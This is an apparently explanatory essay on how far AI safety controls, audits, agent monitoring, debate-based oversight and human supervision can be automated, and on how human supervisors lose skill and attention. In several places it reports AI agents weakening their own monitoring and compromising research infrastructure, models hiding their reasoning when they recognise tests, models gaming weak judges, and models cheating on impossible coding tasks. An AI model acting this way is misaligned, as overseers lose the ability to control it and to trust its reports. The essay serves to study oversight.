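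The agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents came close to a perfect score, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so they hadn't fully solved the underlying problem.

Anthropic has also built agents that audit new models. Transformer describes them as trying to design evaluations, attacking models to find weaknesses, and running open-ended investigations, all with many limitations. Irving, Korbak and Hilton's *Automation collapse* explains how automated testing of this kind can work. An agent gets access to a family of models and a workspace where it can generate data, train models and run them. It then constructs honeypots, situations meant to tempt a model into misbehaving. Finally, a person or a standard check determines whether the model's behavior was bad.

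An auditing agent can miss problems, for example if a model recognises a test and shows only the reasoning its examiners would approve of. It can also raise false alarms. The agent might reword a harmless prompt thousands of times until one version makes the model misbehave. Irving, Korbak and Hilton consider this poor evidence that the model is misaligned, because the prompt is so unlikely to come up in practice. To discount such a finding, someone has to understand in detail how the agent arrived at it. Researchers interviewed by Transformer knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is aligned enough to do safety research independently.

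AI systems also check ordinary software, including the software used in controls. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they are merged. When Anthropic ran it on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed these bugs, so catching a third of them is a real gain. But the test did not measure how many bugs engineers catch that Claude would miss, so it is a good argument for adding an AI reviewer and a weak one for removing human reviewers. Anthropic now describes human review as a bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

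People outside AI companies still do some of the auditing. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reports that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of its own internal review, but its report relied heavily on evidence the public cannot see. METR later went through more of Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster.

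Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. Anthropic will still decide what to do about their findings.

### Monitoring

AI companies have automated monitoring further than any other work on controls. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action, usually within seconds, before the agent carries it out. According to Mint, it analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000 of them, about one in 47,000. If people had reviewed those decisions at a minute each, Anthropic would have needed nearly 100,000 full-time reviewers.

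A separate system examines the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts for more automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases, or one flagged transcript in 2,000, go to people. These reviewers may judge those cases well, but they may never hear of a serious case that the system ranks too low.

The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses a lot. Telling which would require planted attacks, like those Apollo Research ran on Claude Code.

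Monitors are software, so agents that write software may be able to change them. OpenAI's agents did so after taking routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring they worked under. If the monitor is part of the code, an agent told to "clean up this code" or "make this run faster" might switch it off to save time. The payments company could prevent this by letting only its head of security and the deputy change the monitor, as it does with the permission rules. Repairs would then be slower, because those two would have to do them all themselves.

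### Repairs

AI systems already do much of the repair work on software. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally take two or three days. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at the office hours several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them.

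People still do much of the diagnosis. Guo and colleagues asked participants about the most serious difficulty in each task. In 76.0% of 588 such cases, a person got the work moving again, and in 23.0% the agent recovered alone. People took over the task in only 0.7% of cases. They mostly supplied missing context or worked out what had gone wrong, and the agent did the rest. What the agent learned from a failure stayed in that session or its records, so people had to give similar diagnoses again in later tasks.

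These examples concern software in general, and repairs to a control are riskier to delegate. If an agent makes a bad fix to the payments company's software, a test will probably fail, but if it makes a bad fix to the test itself, every test may still pass. A person then has to notice, without any prompt, that the test has become too easy.

### Deciding what to pursue and what to release

OpenAI writes that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The company used that authority on 20 July 2026, when it shut down the service that ran its training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

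People's decisions to restrict a model can change which models a company trains without much changing the total amount of training. In August, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities and restricted work on it to more secure environments. The following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

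AI is also getting better at judging what to do next. Anthropic collected 129 moments in which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the models' answers with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

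The models are more useful for catching people's mistakes than for improving on their good decisions. A researcher who always took the model's advice would lose many of her good choices along with the bad ones, and she can't tell at the time which are which. For now, that is a reason to treat the model as a second opinion and leave the decision with the researcher.

### Levels of automation

Irving, Korbak and Hilton sort automated safety research into levels by what people still do. At the lowest level, people write the overall method and AI fills in details, such as explanations of thousands of a model's internal features. At the next level, AI designs the method and people check it by testing the systems that result. Higher up, AI also invents new experiments and arguments, and people check its reasoning as well as its results. The top level is deference, where people trust the AI to know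 when it is right and no longer check its work.

Transformer puts every current example it mentions on the lowest level of the scale, including Anthropic's auditing agents. Anthropic's April project was one level higher, because agents designed the method, which was tested with a human-written score. The scale also fits work on controls, with some adaptation.

| Task | Level in late 2026 | What a higher level would look like |
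|---|---|---|
| Writing rules for models | At most, AI fills in details | A model drafts the rules, and people look only at how systems trained on them behave |
| Designing tests | Mostly, AI fills in details | People accept new kinds of test that AI invented |
| Running audits | AI fills in details | Agents decide what to look for and when to stop |
| Monitoring agents | People design the monitor, but defer to it on nearly every single action | Agents redesign the monitor too |
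| Repairing controls | AI designs the fix, and people read it or rely on tests | Nobody reads the fix or chooses the tests |
| Deciding on release | People decide | A company releases a model whenever an AI assessment is favourable |

Monitoring fits the scale badly because Irving, Korbak and Hilton were asking who designs a method, and a monitor designed by people can still make a billion decisions that nobody checks. Human review of repairs varies with how busy people are. An engineer who reads a fix checks its reasoning, but on a day with forty fixes to approve, she may only check whether the tests passed.

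Irving, Korbak and Hilton mainly argue that people save less work than they expect when AI designs a method and people check only the results. Suppose the payments company lets an agent invent a new monitor and adopts it if it catches 99 of 100 planted faults. Nobody at the company needs to understand how the monitor works, but the company's confidence in it then depends entirely on the test. Somebody therefore has to establish that the planted faults resemble real ones and that the agent did not tune the monitor to them. People need as good a safety case for this arrangement as for a monitor they had written themselves, and in that sense the higher level "collapses" into the one below.

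The company could avoid this by having people check the agent's reasoning too, but it would need people who can follow that reasoning and spot its mistakes. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Irving, with Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, has since argued that even agents that don't intend sabotage could produce safety assessments that are convincing but catastrophically wrong.

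## Can people check control work they could not do themselves?

People can often judge work that they could not have done. A diner who cannot cook can tell that the soup is too salty, and someone who has failed for an hour to solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a minute. If control work is like this, people could keep auditing AI systems long after the systems become better engineers and auditors than they are. The payments company's head of security would only need to recognise the best possible monitor, not be able to build it.

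Computer scientists have a formal version of this idea. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nearly everyone believes that NP is larger. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses the two classes as an analogy for training AI. People can show a robot arm how to pick up a block. They cannot demonstrate a backflip for a robot whose body is unlike theirs, but they can see whether it landed one. On some harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after studying it. Control work includes tasks of all three kinds.

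### What a proof checker leaves to people

Using a proof checker comes closest to checking a finished sudoku. As with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people can have Lean check the steps and read only the formal statement. That is far less reading, but they need to understand the statement well.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three ways of writing one theorem in Lean. The theorem is that a continuous function on a compact set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a maximum somewhere in the set. The faithful version requires the set to contain at least one point. A version without that condition is false, because an empty set has no point at which to reach a maximum, and Lean would reject any proof of it. The dangerous version swaps the order of two phrases, so that instead of stating that one point is at least as high as all the others, it states only that for every point there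 is some point at least as high. This is true of any function, since each point is as high as itself. Lean would accept a trivial proof, and the certificate would look just like one for the real theorem.

A certificate also covers less than people may assume. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², when the correct form is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the chatbot returned a valid proof with the correct factors, so the certificate did not apply to the original argument.

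The same thing can happen in serious work. OpenAI has proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids, can blow up in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with its Lean version and found that some estimates differ. For example, one bound in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They do not claim that the paper's argument is wrong, and the Lean proof establishes the theorem either way, but reviewers still need to check the written argument separately.

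Translations of proofs into formal code seem to be least faithful when a step is wrong, which is when an auditor most needs them to be accurate. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts examined a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean. They judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. A common cause was that the software corrected a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose dimensions don't match, because the Lean code would not compile otherwise.

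Engineers can check some controls by proof. Suppose an AI system writes a company's payment software, along with a machine-checked proof that no payment above $10,000 leaves without two approvals. The head of security can then skip the code and study only the one-sentence rule that was proved. She still has to notice that the rule allows fifty payments of $9,000 to the same account in one afternoon. The proof greatly reduces the work of checking the software, but someone who knows how fraud works still has to judge whether the rule is adequate.

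### Crisp tasks and fuzzy tasks

In a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis and colleagues call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer, as with proving a theorem. A fuzzy task can still be easy to check. Nobody can write down exact rules for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, yet people are very good at it. Fuzzy tasks are a problem when human judgement on them is systematically flawed. Adding more reviewers doesn't help much then, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

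Much audit work is hard to check. Suppose an AI system designs a test of whether the company's coding agent is honest about its own failures. The test gives the agent 200 impossible tasks, and the agent admits failure on 198 of them. An auditor can easily confirm that the test ran and that the count is correct, but it is much harder to tell whether the test measured honesty. The agent may have recognised that the tasks were staged. Or it may admit failures that anyone would discover within the hour and hide those that would take a year to surface, which are the ones the company cares about. An experienced auditor will have a view on this, but she has no known correct answer to check it against, and another experienced auditor may disagree.

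Sometimes the obvious remedy, measuring the behavior directly, is unsafe. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. For example, to test directly whether an agent would empty customers' accounts if nothing stopped it, a company would have to remove its safeguards. The company relies on indirect evidence instead, and someone has to judge how much that evidence is worth.

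All of this goes into an overall safety assessment, which is a judgement of how likely a new AI system is to be unsafe, given all the evidence. Writing one requires many fuzzy judgements, including one about how the others fit together.

### How a debate works

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work they could not judge unaided. Debate is among the best studied. In the form that Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser, so each system gains by exposing the other's errors.

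"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards it until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side can no longer find a statement that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only one line of argument, not every fact about Alaska and Bali, but if both sides chose their strongest reply at each turn, its result is evidence about all the lines they did not pursue.

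Debate depends on the claim by Irving and colleagues that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. Their proofs concern an idealised judge, a computer program that runs quickly and never errs. Such a judge can settle problems in P without any debate, and problems in NP when one debater offers an answer. Each further turn extends the range of problems it can settle. If the number of turns may grow with the size of the question, that range reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

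Counting prime numbers shows how the judge can settle a large question with little work. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 1,048,576, which is 2 to the power of 20. The answer is 82,025, but one debater claims 82,030. She must then say how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 82,030, so at least one is wrong, and her opponent points to it. She divides that half in the same way. After 20 divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge, who has only had to check the addition so far, does an easy test of whether that number is prime.

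Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) have since calculated how little of a debate such a judge needs to read, in *Debate is efficient with your time*. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other points to a step that does not follow. If the computation has about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits of information: 20 to identify the disputed step, two for its inputs and one for its result.

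These results assume a judge who is always right about the small question at the end. They also assume that the debaters find the best possible moves, and in the 2018 proof they have unlimited computing power to do so. The debaters must also be able to show the judge the relevant facts, since a debate about how a coin landed is useless if the coin stays hidden. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results only analogies.

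Experiments with people soon exposed a problem with the second assumption. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) reports on debates that OpenAI ran in late 2019, with human experts in place of the AI systems. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In the early free-form debates, smart and motivated judges were unreliable even after about an hour. The dishonest debater dodged questions and reinterpreted vague claims when challenged. Stricter rules helped, including one that let a debater put the same question to several copies of the opponent and quote any contradictions. But a dishonest debater could still build an argument so large that the honest one could not find the flaw, despite knowing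 there was one, and the rules counted an argument as correct if nobody could fault it.

Theorists have since found two ways around this problem, each with a drawback. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) lets an honest debater with modest computing power win even against an opponent with unlimited power, but the debater has to write out the whole argument in a form people can judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the debate short by changing the opponent's task. Instead of finding the flaw, the opponent estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the debater making the argument has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. If neither side can locate a flaw, the argument loses. This protects the judge from baffling arguments, but it also rejects sound arguments whose conclusions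 depend on very precise probabilities. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way the researchers had defined a key condition. Three of the co-authors found and fixed it. Even in this mathematical part of the subject, the mistake was in a definition, which a person has to check.

Debate might let a human judge settle a dispute about software without reading the program. In the example from the 2025 paper, one AI system proposes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first system traces the function step by step, the reviewer disputes one call to a software library, and the first system cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library, which the judge can check in a minute. A debate about the honesty test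 would probably end with a question that is harder to settle, such as whether a staged task is similar enough to real work.

### What happens with real judges

Debate helps people judge more accurately, though not by much. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. When a single AI system argued for one of the statements, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8%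 after). Groups whose votes the researchers weighted did better after debate, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but that is still too low for a company to base a safety decision on.

Style affected the verdicts too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical device, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only devices that changed the mind of at least one AI judge, so an average debater would probably gain less. A system trained over thousands of rounds to win might gain more.

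*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. Without debate, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and accuracy peaked at 74.7%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without debate and training on the correct answers. But in early trials the critic won almost every round by writing at great length. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also stopped it from explaining subtle errors properly.

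Whether a critic helps depends on the models involved. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five combinations of a strong model and a weaker AI judge on programming and logic problems. Debate made the judge clearly better in three of them and had no effect in the other two. It worked where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just noting them. A single critique brought nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests that the payments company could test whether its auditors check what an AI critic tells them or just repeat it before relying on one.

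All these experiments hold the difference in ability roughly fixed. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as that gap grows. They had AI models of varying ability play four games in which an overseer tried to stop an opponent from getting away with something. They rated the players with Elo scores, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven. They then estimated how well a trusted model could oversee one 400 points above it in general ability, using a chain of models that each oversee a slightly stronger one. They chose the number of links that gave the best chance of success.

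| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the true answer after reading both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful function hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI system from escaping its developer | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games, but a judge could score 50% by guessing, while guessing hardly ever wins the others. The one encouraging result was that, in the main debate test, stronger judges did better and stronger debaters did not become harder to judge, so an overseer built specially for the task might keep up for longer. The researchers acknowledge that the games are simple, that the opponents misbehaved because they were told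 to, and that many of the hidden functions would have been obvious to a person. The overseers were also all AI models, so the direction of the trend is more useful than the percentages, which cannot be read as forecasts for human auditors.

### Misleading assessments without deceit

In these games an opponent is trying to win, but Bowkis and colleagues set deliberate deception aside. They imagine a developer that uses each generation of AI agents to do the safety research on the next, while people review the results.

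Part of their argument is that training an AI system on reviewers' objections leaves the flaws the reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers grade the system's audit reports during training and mark down every flaw they notice. Its early reports contain 100 kinds of flaw, and the reviewers notice 90. Training removes most of those 90 but not the other ten. The reports improve, and reviewers find less to object to. But nearly all the remaining flaws are of kinds these reviewers have failed to notice, so the company now learns very little from a clean review.

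Agents may also make mistakes unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test see what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Later systems may support their conclusions with arguments that no person can follow. Because agents produce research quickly, reviewers have more to read and less time for each piece.

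Human researchers make hidden mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory persuaded them otherwise. Science usually recovers from such errors because later work exposes them. But if an overall safety assessment is too optimistic, the developer releases an unsafe system that could do irreversible harm before anyone finds the mistake.

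People can combine results wrongly even when each result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten research papers that each give some reason to think a new system is safe, but that all rely on the same theory of why AI models behave as they do. Suppose a company starts with even odds that the system is safe, and each paper doubles the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds rise to 1,024 to 1, and the risk that the system is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers depend on one assumption and are worthless if it is false, and the company considers it 90% likely to be true even after reading them. The 10% chance that it is false, which would put the company back at even odds, contributes a risk of 5%. The total risk is then about 5.1%, roughly fifty times the first figure.

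Another hundred papers resting on the same assumption would barely change this. One paper that also doubled the odds but did not depend on that assumption would halve the risk to about 2.6%. A reviewer therefore does more good by looking for assumptions the papers share than by checking an eleventh paper. But shared assumptions can be hard to see, and AI-written research is likely to have more of them, because the agents share training data and often the same model. The company could reduce the problem by commissioning some of the work from a rival developer's system, although rival systems learn from much of the same text. It could also ask an agent to pick out the few most important papers, but then it would depend on the agent's judgement.

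The risk also builds up over time. If each generation of a system needs a new assessment, and each assessment has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that 20 in a row are all right is about 67%. For a 95% chance that all 20 are right, each would need to be about 99.7% reliable. Engels and colleagues propose measuring such a series by its half-life, the time after which the chance of having avoided any failure drops to one half. At 98%, that is about 34 assessments, or less than six years for a company that releases a new model every two months. This calculation treats errors as independent. If they come from a shared weakness, the whole series is more likely to be free of error, but a company that has made one mistake is more likely to make others. A wrong assessment also might not lead to disaster, because the system could turn out to be harmless or a later audit could catch the problem.

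Bowkis and colleagues think debate doesn't solve the problem of combining evidence. Debate breaks a claim into parts that people can settle, on the assumption that the answers will be straightforward to combine. With safety evidence, the parts are probabilities that depend on one another in ways nobody has fully worked out, and experts still disagree about some of them, such as how relevant an experiment is.

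Their case is strongest on the arithmetic, which applies to anyone who combines evidence, human or not. Their case that AI-made research hides more errors than human research is weaker, because they give good reasons to expect this but do not measure it. Their figures on current systems, such as Claude Opus 4.7 trying to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, concern misbehaviour that people detected.

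### Starting with research that people can test

Joe Carlsmith, who works on Claude's constitution, set out a more hopeful view in 2025. He sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Some research is judged by a number, and anyone can see whether it went up. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate, but researchers can test predictions. The hardest to evaluate is what he calls conceptual research, where neither experiments nor formal proof settles much and people have to judge the arguments themselves. Philosophy and long-range forecasting are examples, and he considers the human record in them poor. Overall safety assessments for very capable systems are at least partly conceptual.

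He argues that much safety research is ordinary science, and that it has advantages over biology or psychology because researchers can run the same model thousands of times, change any part of it, and inspect its internal workings. AI systems could therefore do much of this work while people check it by its results. People could then use this work to study how to evaluate the conceptual part of safety research. For instance, researchers might plant errors in philosophical arguments and see which oversight methods help people find them. Or they might train a system on easy physics problems and test it on harder ones whose answers they know, to learn how far good performance carries over to work nobody has checked.

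Carlsmith also points out that people rarely judge a piece of work by its content alone. Someone who cannot follow string theory can still trust a textbook on it because of what she knows about its authors and reviewers. A detective believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because an ordinary suspect would struggle to invent one. The same alibi should convince him less if the suspect is far cleverer than he is. So as AI systems improve, their conclusions alone will reassure auditors less, and auditors will need to know more about how the systems reached them.

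Carlsmith himself states several limits of the argument. It works much less well if the systems are deliberately deceiving the people who study them, because their behaviour in experiments is then poor evidence of how they will behave elsewhere. He also doubts that any amount of AI help would enable a group of average online workers to evaluate new string theory research. His main hope is for systems about as capable as the best human experts, whose work other experts could review much as they review a colleague's.

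Checking can also be hard when the AI system is honest and the reviewer is an expert. If someone points out a risk that an audit overlooked, the reviewer can usually confirm it, but she has no comparable way to confirm an AI system's report that the audit overlooked nothing. Checking work is easier than doing it when the question is whether a particular flaw exists, but this advantage is much smaller when an auditor has to judge whether any flaw remains, as she does when she signs a report.

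Planted errors partly answer this question, because they let a company estimate how many flaws its reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues recommend mostly the same experiments as Carlsmith, including one where a team hides errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with AI help. They differ from him mainly in being more cautious about how far the results would carry over to questions where no expert knows the answer. The evidence so far gives some support to their caution. For example, the method that Anthropic's agents devised in April did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

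The payments company can test its human auditors before that dispute is settled. It can mix ten reports with planted flaws into fifty that its AI auditor has written, and count how many of the ten the human auditors catch. The count will overstate their ability if the planted flaws are the kind people think of and the real ones are not. But if they catch only four of the ten, the company has learned that their approval is much weaker evidence of a sound report than it had assumed.

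## Do people who supervise AI keep the skill and attention the work needs?

An auditor who catches eight of ten planted flaws this year may catch fewer next year, because she learned to recognise such flaws by building and testing software herself, and AI systems now do most of that work. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described an earlier version of this problem in industrial plants and on flight decks, where computers had taken over routine control and people stayed to step in when something went wrong.

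Designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who have to watch a process that seldom fails and take over when it does. Controlling a failing process takes more skill than controlling a normal one, but these operators have had less practice than their predecessors because the computer has been doing the job, and they practise even less as the computer improves. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. The paper draws on studies of plant operators and pilots, none of whom supervised anything like a language model, so it offers hypotheses about AI that other people have had to test.

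An engineer who approves a dangerous command from the payments company's agent may have lost the skill to recognise it, stopped paying attention, or trusted the agent over her own judgement. The company could find out which by testing her on similar commands. If she misses one when she is fresh and hasn't seen the agent's explanation, she lacks the skill. If she catches it then but misses one late in a long session, her attention is the problem. If she catches them unaided but approves them whenever the agent's explanation is attached, she has automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's answer even when it is wrong.

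### Lost skill

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had 28 years' experience on average. The centres introduced software that detects possible growths during the examination, and whether doctors used it depended on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

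The study was observational, and the two groups of patients differed in sex, sedation and other ways. The researchers adjusted for such differences but did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can greatly affect how much they find. Advanced adenomas matter most, and the number found per examination hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI software during colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's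 rate afterwards differed significantly from its rate before, although some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors did their unassisted examinations in between assisted ones, while the Norwegians did theirs after the software was removed, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade after people stop using AI. Three months seems too short to erase 28 years of skill but long enough to change someone's habits. An earlier study that Zhou cites found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when such software was on. A temporary loss would still matter for supervisors, because they work alongside AI every day and need to judge without its help when it fails.

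Other evidence concerns people who are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for those who had coded by hand, according to Anthropic, which ran the research programme behind the trial. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails). The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

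Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| A question or two, then it wrote the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| It repeatedly fixed or checked their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 | 65% |
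| Requests for code with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| It wrote the code, then they asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

People in the last row worked in nearly the same way as those in the first, but they asked follow-up questions and took four and a half minutes longer. The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so better learners may simply have asked better questions. The trial covered at most 35 minutes of work with a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which require even less thought from the user, but they did not test this.

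Two other studies had similar findings. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) gave people logic puzzles and found that cheaper access to AI led them to use it more, and that those who asked AI for help did worse once it was taken away. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records suggested heavier reliance on AI improved more slowly, but the study found no such link among users who had reached elite contests. The researchers think qualifying for those contests, where AI is banned, selects people who use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practising.

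None of these people was supervising an AI agent. The doctors and programmers were using AI to do their own work, and the puzzle solvers were learning. But the results apply fairly well to engineers who use coding agents, since they are expected to do their work through the agent and check it at the same time. They apply less well to outside auditors who still investigate by hand.

### Lost attention

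Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments, which found that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. She adds that making people write down readings doesn't solve this, because they can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Approving an agent's actions can be just as uneventful. Suppose the engineer at the payments company approves 200 actions a day, and one action in 1,000 has a serious fault, so she encounters about one a week. If she approved everything without looking, she would be right 99.9% of the time.

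Anthropic's tests of Claude Code's permission prompts give an idea of how many of those faults she would catch. The 1,053 paid testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands when these came early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the engineer did as well as the testers, catching 17% of the faults in her first 50 actions each day and 5% in the other 150, she would catch 8% overall. In a 46-week working year she would stop about four and approve 42. She would notice a serious fault about once every three months, and since nobody would tell her about the others until they did damage, she would have good reason to think the agent nearly faultless.

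Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands the check missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught 14% of all the commands but only about 5% of those the check missed, which suggests that the commands that were hard for the check were hard for people too. A second reviewer who misses the same things as the first adds much less than her own success rate would suggest.

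People also respond to too many prompts by turning them off, an extreme form of approval fatigue in which they no longer decide whether to approve the actions those prompts covered. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that let an agent do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

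The figures from real work are less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their mode, and an AI model graded the harm, so the difference may partly reflect different kinds of work. Anthropic has an interest in the result, but these numbers are the most direct evidence here about people supervising AI agents, and the fall in attention over a session agrees with decades of research on other machines.

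### Undue trust

Skilled, attentive reviewers can still defer to an automated system. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots used automated systems that sometimes failed to flag problems or gave faulty prompts. The pilots made errors in around 55% of these cases, even though the information they needed was available in the cockpit. Those systems were not AI in the present sense, so applying the finding to AI supervision is an extrapolation.

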